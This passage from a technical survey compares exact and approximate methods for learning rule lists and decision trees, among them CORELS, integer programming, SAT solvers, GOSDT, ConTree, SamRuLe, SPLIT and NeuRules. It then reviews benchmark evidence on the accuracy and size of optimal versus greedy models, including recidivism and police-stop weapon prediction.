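- The C++ program stops when its tree exceeds 100,000 nodes, according to its documentation, CORELS's *Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS*. The recidivism search at λ = 0.005 and the police-stop search at λ = 0.01 both exceed this limit, even with every optimisation switched on.
- The same program leaves the permutation map off unless the user asks for it, and applies the equivalent-points bound only if the user supplies an additional file. These were the two most important parts in the experiments above. The manual for the previous R version, *R Binding for the 'Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS (Corels)' Learner*, lists the same defaults.
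- The documentation of the Python package, PyCORELS, gives a default limit of 1,000 nodes. Even the 0.61-second search at λ = 0.04 stored 2,200 prefixes in total.
- imodels, a Python library of interpretable models, raises the limit to 10,000. If the CORELS package is missing, it gives a warning and fits a greedy rule list instead.

A comparison that uses CORELS with default settings may be testing a list that nobody has proved optimal. The list may still be the best one, since the best list often appears early in the search, but the run does not prove it.

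The imodels version also discards antecedents that apply to fewer than 1% of the records. This is safe at its default penalty of λ = 0.01, but if a user lowers λ to 0.005 without also lowering the 1% threshold, the filter can remove rules that an optimal list needs.

No faster program has replaced CORELS for exactly the same problem. *Falling Trees*, published in September 2026, still calls it unique in fully optimising rule lists, which is a slight overstatement because Yu and colleagues also find provably optimal lists, though they count conditions instead of rules. Rudin and Ertekin minimise the same objective with a general-purpose solver, but Angelino and colleagues say such solvers cannot match the speed of CORELS. Systopia, a research lab at the University of British Columbia that works on CORELS, lists support for more than two classes, larger feature sets and continuous features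 as work in progress on its *Interpretable Machine Learning* page.

Most later work has gone into decision trees. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, they have had the most sustained attention of any interpretable model trained by exact optimisation. Restricting a fast tree method to rule lists can make it slower. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* tried this with its program for finding all near-optimal trees, and the rule-list version was slower than the original, often by a factor of up to 100.

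The clearest speedup for rule lists comes from searching a small random sample of the records, as Pellegrina and Vandin do, and giving up the proof that a list is exactly optimal for the full data. Their method took as little as a hundredth of the time CORELS needed, and the errors of its lists on the full data differed only slightly from the optimum.

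## Other exact and near-exact methods

CORELS is fast because it minimises a single objective, takes its antecedents from a fixed set, and builds only rule lists. Some other methods drop one of these restrictions and usually take longer. Others keep the restrictions but give up part of the proof of optimality.

### Integer programming

An *integer program* is the problem of choosing values for variables, some of which must be whole numbers, to minimize a linear sum under linear constraints. Rudin and Ertekin formulate rule-list learning as an integer program. Their method generates candidate rules from the data, then uses a general-purpose solver to assign each one a height. The list is the rules ordered from highest to lowest. The candidates include two default rules, one for each label. The higher default ends the list, and the rules below it have no effect.

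If the penalty per condition is zero, the objective is the same as for CORELS. But the program has to use linear constraints to express which rule captures which record, and the natural way to do this takes one yes/no variable for every pair of a record and a rule. For the recidivism data, with 6,217 records and 122 antecedents, that is about 760,000 variables.

The solver also works by branch and bound, but it gets its lower bounds by dropping the requirement that variables be whole numbers and solving the easier problem that remains. The solution may then assign half of a record to one rule and half to another, so its error can be far below that of any real list, in which case the bound rules out little of the search space.

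With an integer program, a user can limit false positives by adding a constraint, or favor certain features by adding a term to the objective, and the solver's proof of optimality stays valid. In CORELS, someone has to work out again which bounds still hold after such a change, as happened with falling and fair lists. The two approaches can also be combined. The fairness test that Aïvodji and colleagues added to CORELS, which looks for four whole numbers compatible with a prefix, is a small integer program.

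However, the solver is slow. Yu and colleagues note that Rudin and Ertekin used data sets with up to 3,000 records and 60 features, and that the solver could not prove its lists optimal on them. In one experiment, Rudin and Ertekin stopped the solver after two hours. It does finish when there are very few candidate rules. In their toy example, the records are completed games of tic-tac-toe, labeled by whether X won. With 11 candidate rules and two defaults, the solver needs a few seconds. CART and C5.0, the successor to C4.5, did not find the winning pattern on these data at any setting the researchers tried.

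Results for trees show the same weakness more clearly. Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, ran two integer-programming methods on 16 data sets to find the best tree of depth two, which has at most three splits. Each method had four hours and up to eight threads. One finished on two data sets. The other finished on none and usually stopped with a gap of 100% between its best tree and its lower bound, so it had proved almost nothing about how close that tree was to optimal.

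According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, better algorithms and hardware have together made the leading general solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. New formulations for trees also continue to appear. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) uses column generation, in which the solver starts with a few of the variables and adds others only when they could improve the solution. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) adds extra variables to the formulation itself, which usually makes the relaxed problem a closer match to the original.

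### Satisfiability solvers

A *SAT solver* takes a logical formula in yes/no variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Yu and colleagues use one to look for a rule list or rule set that classifies every training record correctly with exactly N literals, counting each condition and each predicted label as one literal. They start with a small N and raise it by one at a time until the solver succeeds. Because the solver failed at every smaller N, the result is the smallest possible.

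For a rule set, the formula describes the model as a row of N nodes. Each node holds either a condition or a label, and a label closes the current rule. One group of variables records which feature or label each node uses, and another whether that feature must be true or false. A third has one variable for each record and node, which is true if the record matches the rule up to that point. The constraints then say that:

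- each node has exactly one feature or label, and the last node has a label;
- every record matches at the start of each rule, and stops matching once it fails a condition;
- a record that still matches when the rule reaches its label must have that label;
- every record reaches the end of at least one rule.

For a list, the formula also has to keep track of which records an earlier rule has already captured.

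Yu and colleagues give an example with eight items and five features, A to E. The smallest list that makes no errors is "if A, yes; otherwise, if B, no; otherwise, if C, yes; otherwise, no". It has seven literals, while the smallest rule set for the same items needs 11. B holds for one item labelled yes and two labelled no, so "if B, no" would make a mistake on its own, but it makes none in the list because the rule for A has already captured the item labelled yes.

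Yu and colleagues object to preparing the candidates in advance because a step that mines rules one at a time may throw out a rule that is only good in a certain position. The objection applies less to CORELS, which discards antecedents based on support, not accuracy. It matters more for long conditions. With 100 features there are 161,700 ways to choose three, and CORELS would need each as a separate candidate, whereas in the SAT formula a third condition adds just one node. In the data sets of the main CORELS paper, they count at most 28 yes/no features and 189 candidate rules.

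The formula instead grows with the number of records. The three-rule recidivism list has nine literals, so a formula for lists of that size needs a variable for every pair of node and record. With nine nodes and 6,217 records, that is about 56,000 variables, plus any others the formula uses.

No list classifies the recidivism records without error, so the method has to allow errors and minimize them along with the list's size. In a *MaxSAT* problem, some clauses of the formula are hard and must be true, while others are soft and carry weights. The solver satisfies all the hard clauses and maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. If each correctly classified record and each unused literal earns a weight, the solution is the list with the lowest sum of errors and literal penalties. Yu and colleagues report that for such sparse models, counting literals makes the computation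 no harder than counting rules.

SAT did better than integer programming in the depth-two test by Brita and colleagues, but ran out of time on eight of the 16 data sets.

### When a smallest list is provably easy to find

Neither kind of solver comes with a useful limit on its running time. Ordyniak and colleagues proved one for finding the smallest error-free list. Let s be the number of literals in that list, and h the largest number of features in which two records with different labels differ.

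Their algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly picks a record that the current list does not classify correctly. Each rule already in the list has a witness, which is a record that the rule must capture in the finished list. If a rule has captured the new record and given it the wrong label, there are two kinds of repair:

- Insert a new rule for the record somewhere above the one that captured it. There are at most s + 1 places.
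- Add a condition to the rule that captured it, so that the record no longer matches but the witness still does. The two have different labels, so they differ in at most h features, and there are at most h conditions to try.

The algorithm tries every repair. Each one adds a literal, so no branch of the search needs more than s steps. The running time is therefore at most proportional to

(h + s + 1)^s × s × (number of records)

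The total number of features does not appear in this bound. Researchers call such a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* because the running time grows faster than polynomially only in the chosen parameters. Ordyniak and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, and they cite evidence that h is fairly small in real data.

The bound shows where the difficulty comes from, but it is far from a practical estimate. In the example with eight items, h is 4 and s is 7, which gives 12⁷, or about 36 million branches, for a list that a person could find with pencil and paper. In the recidivism data, two people differ in at most 12 of the 17 yes/no features, because a difference in any of the six attributes turns one feature off and another on. With nine literals, the bound would be about 10¹² branches.

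### Why trees split into separate problems

Most of the recent progress in exact learning has come from *dynamic programming*, which breaks a problem into smaller ones and stores their answers. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, a program that uses dynamic programming to minimise a tree's error rate plus a penalty of λ for each leaf.

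Suppose a tree first splits the records on feature a. Every later question on the left side concerns only the records with a, and every question on the right only those without it. The errors and leaves on one side don't depend on what happens on the other. The best tree that starts with a therefore consists of the best tree for each side, and its score is the sum of their scores. If R*(D) is the lowest score for a set of records D, with errors as a fraction of the whole data set, then

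R*(D) = the smaller of the score of a single leaf and the minimum over all features j of [R*(D with j) + R*(D without j)]

If each side has 1,000 possible subtrees, a million combinations are possible, but the program has to score only 2,000 subtrees.

In the 100-record example, take λ = 0.06 and let the tree split only on a, b or c. After a split on a, the best subtree on each side splits on b, makes no errors and has two leaves, for a score of 0.12. The total is 0.24. After a split on c, the best subtree on each side is a single leaf with ten errors, which scores 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, for a total of 0.32. A tree with no split scores 0.56. So a beats c, which is the opposite of what CART concludes. CART compares the two immediately after the split, and dynamic programming compares them after completing both in the best way. (These scores are λ higher than the ones for the same trees earlier,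 because GOSDT counts leaves and not splits.)

The separate problems also recur. The 25 records with both a and b form the same group whether the tree tests a or b first, so the program solves the problem for that group only once. With 20 yes/no features, there are 1,860,480 paths of four tests, but only 77,520 different sets of answers, ignoring order.

GOSDT identifies each subproblem by the records it contains, stored as a bit vector. If nobody aged 18–20 in a data set has more than 3 priors, then "aged 18–20" and "aged 18–20 with at most 3 priors" select the same people, so GOSDT solves that subproblem once. An earlier program, DL8.5, identifies subproblems by their conditions and would solve it twice.

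GOSDT can also discard a split before it has fully solved the problems below it. Each problem starts with an upper bound equal to the score of a single leaf, and a lower bound equal to λ plus the errors that any tree must make on identical records with different labels. When the bounds of a smaller problem tighten, the program updates the larger problems that contain it. It discards a split as soon as the lower bounds of the two problems below it add up to more than the upper bounds of the two problems below some other split. Lin and colleagues say that GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of records and works best with a small or medium number of features.

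The argument requires an objective that adds up over the two subtrees. A fairness constraint, for example, may require yes-predictions to be about equally common in two groups. The most accurate left subtree may then favour one group so strongly that no right subtree can compensate, while a slightly less accurate one would have worked. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) identifies exactly which objectives allow the subtrees to be solved separately. A central requirement is *order preservation*: if one left subtree beats another, it must still be at least as good after the same right subtree is added to both. The resulting program, STreeD, found optimal trees of depth four and five on 25 data sets with yes/no features. It was much faster than integer programming on the other objectives tested.

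### What a rule list offers instead

Like a split in a tree, a rule divides the records in two, but only the records it doesn't capture need further work. Both sides of a tree split may need further splitting, so a program has only estimates for each side until it has solved it. Lin and colleagues describe finding an optimal tree as exponentially harder than finding an optimal rule list.

A search over rule lists can also reuse results, though CORELS does so only for prefixes that contain the same antecedents in different orders. A table like GOSDT's, keyed by the uncaptured records, would detect every case that the equivalent-support bound covers, but each key for the recidivism data would take 777 bytes, compared with six for a three-rule prefix in CORELS.

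### Numbers without bins

Both CORELS and GOSDT need yes/no features. To handle a numeric feature exactly, a program has to consider a threshold between every two neighbouring values, which can mean thousands of yes/no features. One popular shortcut skips any threshold between two neighbouring records with the same label. This is harmless for a tree with a single split, because moving the threshold to the edge of the run of equal labels never adds errors. Lin and colleagues show that the shortcut can lower accuracy in larger trees. On a small data set with two features, the best tree is 93.5% accurate, and the best tree that uses only the remaining thresholds is 92.2% accurate. Three different exact solvers confirmed both figures.

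ConTree, by Brita and colleagues, works directly on numeric features. It relies on a bound that took too much computation to use often in CORELS and GOSDT's predecessor: if two sets of records are nearly the same, their best scores are too. Suppose the best tree with its first split at age 24 makes 12 errors, and the program already has a tree with 10. Moving the threshold changes the lowest possible number of errors by at most the number of people who switch sides, so any threshold that moves two people or fewer cannot give a better tree. When the records are sorted, a single subtraction gives the number of people who switch. The program solves the problem for a threshold in the middle, discards the nearby thresholds that the bound rules out, and continues with the intervals on either side. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* uses the same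 kind of step to eliminate thresholds.

For trees of depth two, the most effective version of this idea eliminated 99.6% of the subproblems on average. A special routine for the last two levels made the search another 320 times faster. At depth three, ConTree was on average 63 times faster than Quant-BnB, the previous best method for numeric features. At depth four, it found the best tree and proved it optimal within four hours on 12 of the 16 data sets.

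ConTree's running time depends more on the number of features than on the number of records. A data set with 196,045 records and three features took three and a half minutes at depth four, while one with 1,552 records and 27 features took nearly three and a half hours. Accepting a tree that is provably within one percentage point of the best is much faster, and on one data set of 14,318 records it cut the time from more than four hours to 191 seconds. ConTree limits the depth of the tree but adds no penalty for leaves, so it can use all 16 leaves of a depth-four tree to correct a handful of errors.

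When a user interrupts one of these dynamic programming methods, it may have perfected one side of the tree and barely started on the other, whereas CORELS returns a complete list. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) points out that the resulting tree can be worse than a greedy one, and develops a search that does better when stopped early. *Literati* (2026) pursues the same goal for trees whose splits can divide a feature's values more flexibly than a single threshold can.

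*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) shrinks the problem before solving it. It restricts STreeD to a set of candidate features and merges records that agree on all of them into one weighted record. With ten yes/no features and two labels, at most 2,048 records can remain, even if the data set has millions of rows. Merging loses no information, but the proof of optimality covers only trees that use the candidate features.

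*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT with guesses from a black-box model, such as a boosted ensemble of small trees. The search considers only the thresholds the ensemble uses. It also takes the ensemble's errors on a group of records as a guess at the lower bound, assuming that a single small tree won't do better there. If that guess is wrong, the search may discard the best tree.

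### Solving a sample exactly

Pellegrina and Vandin's method, SamRuLe, runs the exact solver CORELS on a random sample of the records, with a cap on the number of rules. This raises the question of how large the sample must be.

The user picks three numbers. ε and θ say how far from the best the result may be, and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. If R* is the lowest score of any list on the full data, SamRuLe guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a list whose score on the full data is at most

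R* + ε × max(R*, θ)

This guarantee follows from three facts. The list chosen on the sample scores at least as well there as the best list for the full data. That best list scores about the same on the sample as on the full data, since it does not depend on the sample. And the chosen list can't score much worse on the full data than on the sample, because the limited complexity of short lists bounds this difference for all of them at once.

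Let k be the maximum number of rules, z the maximum number of conditions in a rule and d the number of features. Write ω = kz × ln(2ed/z) + 2 and L = ln(2/δ), where e is 2.718. The required sample size is the smallest m for which

√(3θL/m) + √[2(θ + √(3θL/m))(ω + L)/m] + 2(ω + L)/m ≤ εθ

One of the paper's data sets, SUSY, has 5 million particle physics records and 179 yes/no features. For at most five rules with one condition each, ω is 36.4. With ε = 0.5, θ = 0.025 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 37,800 records, less than 1% of the data.

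That guarantee is loose, since it allows a list that scores 0.375 when the best list scores 0.25. Setting θ = 0.25 and ε = 0.04 guarantees a score within one percentage point of the best when the best is at most 0.25, but this requires about 396,000 records. The sample size does not depend on the size of the data set, so sampling helps greatly with millions of records but not with a few thousand. Even at the loose setting, a three-rule list from 122 antecedents needs about 26,000 records, four times as many as the recidivism data contain.

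In practice, SamRuLe's lists are much closer to optimal than the formula guarantees. Pellegrina and Vandin ran SamRuLe ten times on each of eight data sets. On census data used to predict high income, the optimal list scores 0.176. Each of the ten runs returned either that list or one of two variants with a different second rule, which score 0.1763 and 0.1775. SBRL, the program for Bayesian rule lists, returned a list scoring 0.238 on the same data. SBRL matched or nearly matched SamRuLe on four of the eight data sets and did worse on the others.

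SamRuLe ran up to 100 times faster than CORELS in a test that favours sampling. Six of the eight data sets were small, and the researchers copied every record in them 100 or 200 times to reach about a million rows, which adds computation for CORELS but no information. The other two, SUSY and a set of 11 million records with 531 features, were already large. RIPPER had not finished on the second of these after 12 hours.

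### Exact at the top, greedy at the bottom

Greedy learning is most harmful near the root of a tree, where a bad split affects more records. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents SPLIT, an algorithm based on this observation. The user sets a maximum depth and a smaller *lookahead depth*. SPLIT searches all combinations of splits down to the lookahead depth, assuming that a greedy algorithm will finish each branch. After finding the best top part of the tree, it replaces the greedy branches with optimal subtrees from GOSDT.

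On the 100 records, with a maximum depth of two and a lookahead depth of one, SPLIT tries a, b and c at the root. After a split on a, the greedy step splits on b, which separates the labels, and the tree scores 0.24. After a split on c, the greedy step finds nothing worth adding, and the score is 0.32. SPLIT picks a or b, which tie, and reaches the optimum. Like the method by Gao and colleagues, SPLIT judges a split by a greedy subtree below it, but it considers several levels of splits together and minimises errors plus leaf penalties directly.

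For n records, k features, maximum depth d and lookahead depth l, the running time without reuse of subproblems is at most proportional to

n(d − l) × k^(l+1) + n × k^(d−l)

The first term covers the search at the top and the second covers the optimal subtrees at the bottom. Their sum is smallest when l = (d − 1)/2, about half of d. A full search can take time proportional to n(2k)^d. With 100 features and a depth of five, the worst case is about 4 million × n for lookahead to depth two and 320 billion × n for the full search. GOSDT's bounds avoid much of this work, so the real difference is smaller. A variant called LicketySPLIT looks one level ahead, fixes that split, and repeats the procedure on each side. Its running time grows only with n × k² × d².

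On Washington bicycle-rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. LicketySPLIT usually took about one second. Babbar and colleagues report that their algorithms are often more than 100 times faster than other methods, except when the penalty is so high that the best tree is tiny and every program finishes in about a second.

The researchers describe SPLIT's loss in the objective as negligible. Their plots support this, since SPLIT and GOSDT have similar regularised test losses for most penalties, but test losses don't bound the distance from the training optimum. The researchers prove weaker results. SPLIT's training score is never worse than that of a greedy entropy tree with the same limits, and for some data SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate while greedy learning barely beats guessing. Finding the optimality gap of a particular SPLIT tree still requires an exact solver.

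### Learning the whole list by gradient descent

The methods described so far search among discrete choices. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) replaces these with smooth ones, as in training a neural network. Its method, NeuRules, needs no binning of features, learns the thresholds, conjunctions and rule order together, and handles more than two classes.

A condition such as "older than 24" is either true or false. Moving the threshold from 24 to 24.1 usually changes no prediction, so the slope (gradient) of the error is zero, and an algorithm that follows it cannot tell which way to move the threshold. A *differentiable relaxation* makes the condition true to a degree. For example, a smooth curve around the threshold might give a 25-year-old a value of 0.62, and a small shift of the threshold then changes that value slightly. The order of the rules can be relaxed too, so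 that every matching rule contributes to the prediction in proportion to a learned priority. During training, the algorithm gradually sharpens these soft choices (annealing) until each condition is simply true or false and one rule decides each prediction, as in an ordinary rule list. Xu and colleagues also reshape the gradients to steer the method toward rules with few conditions.

Pellegrina and Vandin mention an earlier continuous relaxation of rule lists, which Okajima and Sadamasa published in 2019. Xu and colleagues report that NeuRules consistently beats both combinatorial and neural competitors on many different data sets. They released the Python code in October 2025.

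Like a greedy program, NeuRules gives no lower bound, but it can propose thresholds. An analyst could give the conditions it finds to CORELS as candidates, and CORELS's certificate would then cover every list those conditions can form.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Guarantee | Input | Objective | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS | Best list from the candidates | Yes/no antecedents, prepared in advance | Errors + λ per rule | Hundreds of thousands of records, up to 189 candidates |
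| Integer programming (Rudin and Ertekin) | Best list from the candidates, if the solver finishes | Rules prepared in advance, plus linear constraints | Errors + penalties per rule and per condition | Up to 3,000 records and 60 features, without proof of optimality |
| SAT and MaxSAT | Smallest error-free list, or best trade-off | Yes/no features | Number of literals, or errors + penalty per literal | One variable or more for each pair of record and literal |
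| GOSDT | Best tree | Yes/no features, including all thresholds | Errors (or another loss) + λ per leaf | Tens of thousands of records, few to moderately many features |
| STreeD | Best tree within a size limit | Yes/no features | Any objective that allows separate subtrees | Depth four and five on 25 data sets |
| ConTree | Best tree, or within a chosen gap | Numbers | Errors, with a depth limit | Depth four on 12 of 16 data sets, up to 196,045 records |
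| SamRuLe | Within ε × max(R*, θ) of the best, with probability 1 − δ | Yes/no features | Errors + penalty per rule, with a cap on rules | 11 million records, 531 features |
| SPLIT | No worse in training than a greedy entropy tree | Yes/no features | Errors + λ per leaf, with a depth limit | Depth four to six, often over 100 times faster than exact methods |
| NeuRules | None | Features without binning, two or more classes | Smooth approximation of a rule list's loss | A wide range of data sets |

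## Accuracy and size: optimal models against greedy and black-box ones

Exact methods minimise errors on the training records, but users care about accuracy on new cases. Most of the evidence on whether exact search improves that accuracy comes from decision trees, because fast solvers have let researchers compute optimal trees for many data sets. There is much less evidence on rule lists.

### Greedy and optimal trees of the same size

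The largest comparison is by van der Linden and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026. On 109 public data sets with yes/no labels and between 250 and about 89,000 records each, they compared STreeD, which finds optimal trees, with CART, which grows trees greedily and then prunes them. Cross-validation set the number of splits for STreeD and the pruning for CART. Both methods used the same yes/no features, made by cutting each numeric feature at ten points, so only the search differed. On records not used to build the trees, the optimal trees were more accurate at all three depth limits, and each difference was statistically significant.

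| Depth limit | Most leaves allowed | Average advantage of optimal trees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 32 | 1.7 points |

An average advantage of 1.6 percentage points means 16 more correct predictions per 1,000 cases. The advantage varies widely across data sets, and Babbar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it reached ten points on some of those it tested.

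Van der Linden and colleagues also checked whether the result depends on their set-up. With the original numeric features, the solver ConTree finished 92 of the data sets within 24 hours, and its trees led by 1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 at depth four. These gaps are nearly as large as before but were not statistically significant. They then used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Optimal trees were clearly better at depth three. At depth five they were 0.9 points ahead on average, but CART had the better average rank because it won by a little on more data sets and lost by a lot on a few. A user with one data set can therefore expect a small gain from exact search but can't rely on it.

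Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. So the main benefit of exact search is a smaller tree with about the same accuracy.

The *area under the size-error curve*, the average test error over a range of tree sizes, measures this benefit without fixing one size. The researchers used sizes from one to 16 leaves. If a larger tree does worse than a smaller one, they use the smaller tree's error for both sizes, since a user would not choose the larger tree. For example, if the optimal trees with one to four leaves have errors of 40%, 30%, 24% and 24%, and the greedy trees have errors of 40%, 34%, 30% and 24%, the averages are 29.5% and 32%. Both methods reach 24%, but the greedy method needs one more leaf to do so. On the 109 data sets, optimal trees trained to minimise errors had a significantly smaller area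 than CART's. The measure slightly underestimates both methods' errors, because it uses the test records to decide which sizes to keep.

A second benchmark was less favourable to optimal trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable classifiers, including GOSDT and ordinary greedy trees of depth six or less, on 79 data sets. Predictive performance was about equal, with a slight edge for the greedy trees. GOSDT's trees were much smaller but took about 100 times longer to train. The study scored models by F1, which combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. F1 differs most from the error rate when one class is rare, and GOSDT's results were unusually sensitive to class imbalance. The GOSDT runs also had a 300-second time limit for the final tree. In both benchmarks,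 exact search gave smaller trees at similar accuracy. They differ on whether it also adds a point or so of accuracy, and on that question the study by van der Linden and colleagues is better evidence because it trained and tested on the same measure.

In a third comparison, *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) trained small trees that answer some cases and pass the others to a black box. On average over 15 data sets, the error rates of exact search and two greedy methods were within 0.60 points of one another. On several small data sets they differed by up to 10.9 points, but no method was consistently best. The black box can make up for a poor tree by taking the hard cases, so these results are weaker evidence about models that have to answer every case.

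### Why earlier studies disagreed

Bertsimas and Dunn reported in 2017 that optimal trees beat CART by one to two points of accuracy on new data. In 2021, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that CART often beat optimal trees, and they questioned whether those trees were really optimal. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the two studies differed mainly in how large they let CART's trees grow.

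Bertsimas and Dunn limited CART to the same depth as their own trees, at most four. When they let CART grow to depth ten, it was negligibly more accurate than their trees. Zharmagambetov and colleagues let CART grow to depth 30 and compared it with published results for optimal trees of depth four or less. They also ran GOSDT with such a high penalty per leaf that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any data set, and on most data sets it ran out of time after two hours. Their finding that larger trees can be more accurate is correct, but it is little evidence about how optimal search compares with greedy search.

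Poor tuning explains other conflicts. Sullivan and colleagues (2024) concluded that a Bayesian method beats optimal trees, but they averaged each setting's results over all data sets instead of choosing the best setting for each one, and they limited the depth of every method except their own. Another comparison fixed the optimal method at depth four but tuned the rival methods, most of which could grow to depths of seven to ten.

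### Does exact search overfit?

Dietterich argued in 1995 that optimal methods are more likely to overfit, drawing on experiments by Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, who called the problem *oversearching*. A program that searches every possible model is more likely to find one that fits the training data by accident than a greedy program, which considers far fewer. The generalisation bound from earlier can't settle the matter, because it covers every list in the class, whether or not a program considers that list, and greedy models may overfit much less than the bound allows.

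Whether optimal trees are more accurate than greedy ones depends on tuning. Van der Linden and colleagues trained trees of depth three on growing samples from three large data sets (Electricity, Covertype and Higgs). Without tuning, the optimal trees overfitted the small samples and were less accurate than CART trees of the same depth. When cross-validation chose the number of splits, the optimal trees were consistently more accurate than depth-limited CART, even on the small samples. On large samples, tuning made little difference.

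They also generated data from random trees of depth three and flipped up to half of the training labels. The optimal trees were more accurate than CART at every noise level, whether or not CART had a depth limit. With many flipped labels, CART without a depth limit did worst and grew much larger trees, although cross-validation chose its pruning. These data favour the exact method somewhat, since a small tree produced the labels. When a linear formula produced them, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the optimal trees at low noise, with a much larger tree, and the optimal trees caught up as the noise increased.

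Dietterich was therefore right about exact search with no control on size, and several later critics tested it in that same setting. CORELS controls size with the penalty λ, provided that λ is not tiny. On the recidivism data, Angelino and colleagues found that average training accuracy never exceeded average test accuracy by more than about one point, either for CORELS or for the tree and rule-list methods they compared it with.

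### Does the gap close with more data?

Murthy and Salzberg found that greedy trees become more accurate as the amount of noise-free data grows. Costa and Pedreira (2023) inferred that the difference between greedy and optimal trees might disappear with enough records.

On synthetic data from trees with eight leaves, CART and the optimal method both predict new cases perfectly above 1,000 records, but CART needs 11 leaves and the optimal tree needs eight. If CART is limited to the true depth of three, its accuracy levels off at about 98%. Even with a limit of four, it doesn't recover the tree. More records don't help, because they only confirm the greedy choices CART was already making. Adding irrelevant features lowers CART's accuracy but doesn't change the optimal method's.

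Depth-limited CART plateaus in the same way on the three large data sets. Without a depth limit, CART keeps improving with more training records, and its trees reach tens of thousands of nodes. With 10,000 training records from Electricity, an optimal tree with eight leaves is about as accurate as a CART tree with more than 100 leaves, but with more records the larger tree is more accurate.

This last result has more to do with the size limit than with the search. A model with eight leaves soon learns all it can express, while a large one can use more records to learn finer distinctions. More data can therefore widen the accuracy gap between short and large models, however well the program optimises the short one.

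### How much of this applies to rule lists

Greedy lists and greedy trees both go wrong because a rule or split that looks best alone may not belong in the best model. It's therefore reasonable to expect an optimal list to beat a greedy list of the same length, on average. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because a three-rule list has only four leaves, fewer than most of the trees in the depth-limit experiments, and lists can't branch. *Falling Trees* calls falling rule lists a highly restricted class and reports that its falling trees match or outperform them. However, the lists in that comparison came from a random search, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

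Direct comparisons of optimal and greedy lists come mostly from the CORELS paper and cover only a few data sets. If the results for trees also hold for lists, exact search should improve accuracy by at most one or two percentage points over a well-tuned greedy method, and sometimes not at all.

### Finding weapons in police stops

Besides recidivism, Angelino and colleagues tested how well CORELS predicts which police searches in New York will find a weapon. Weapons are rare, so the researchers report two rates. The *true-positive rate* is the share of weapons the model would find, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of people without a weapon whom it would flag.

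Their larger data set has 325,800 stops from 2008 to 2012, and officers found a weapon in 3.3% of them. Goel and colleagues (2016) had already proposed a simple scoring rule for these stops. They started from a regression model with 7,705 variables, cut it to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded the weights to whole numbers. The officer adds

- 3 points if the reason for the stop was a suspicious object,
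- 1 point if it was a suspicious bulge, and
- 1 point for sights and sounds of criminal activity,

and searches the person if the total reaches a threshold.

The rounding leaves the scoring rule few thresholds, with none between 1 and 2. At a threshold of 1, any of the three signs is enough, and the rule selects over 30% of the stops. At 2, the rule requires a suspicious object or both of the other signs, and it finds less than 25% of the weapons. The CORELS lists fill this gap. They all find at least 40% of the weapons while selecting well under 25% of the stops, and some lists learned at λ = 0.005 find at least half. The best list finds about as many weapons as the scoring rule does at a threshold of 1, with significantly fewer searches. The lists have two or about four rules plus the default, so they are about as short as the scoring rule, which has three weights and a threshold, and they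 need no arithmetic.

This is a good result for short lists, but it compares CORELS with a heuristic whose creators had deliberately simplified it. A better-rounded score might also fill the gap. Both models learned from people officers chose to frisk or search, so the rates may not hold for people officers stopped and let go without either.

On the smaller set of 29,595 stops from 2014, Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with seven other methods. Logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, found the most weapons and raised the most false alarms. CORELS, with three rules at λ = 0.01, found an intermediate share of the weapons and had a relatively low false-positive rate. Neither result is inherently better, because finding more weapons meant flagging more people without one. About 5% of these stops turned up a weapon, so raising the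 true-positive rate by one percentage point finds 0.5 more weapons per 1,000 stops, while raising the false-positive rate by one point flags 9.5 more people who have no weapon. To choose between the models, a police force would have to decide how many needless searches it would accept for each additional weapon found.

The seven competing methods ran with default settings in this test. For the tree and rule-list methods, the researchers also varied the settings and plotted the rates against model size. CORELS reached similar rates with short lists, while C4.5 produced large trees at every setting they tried.

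### Black boxes for tables in 2026

The strongest competitors on tables of data have changed since the CORELS paper. *Boosted trees*, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, add up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They compete with newer neural networks and with *tabular foundation models*, which are networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables. Given a new table, these models take its training records as input and predict the missing labels directly.

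*TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one such model, tests it on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets that its maintainers selected from 1,053. The report compares it with models that include boosted trees, neural networks, other foundation models and AutoGluon, a system that combines many models automatically. TabArena's interpretable entries include logistic regression and the *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up one learned curve per feature, but all of them are longer than a three-rule list.

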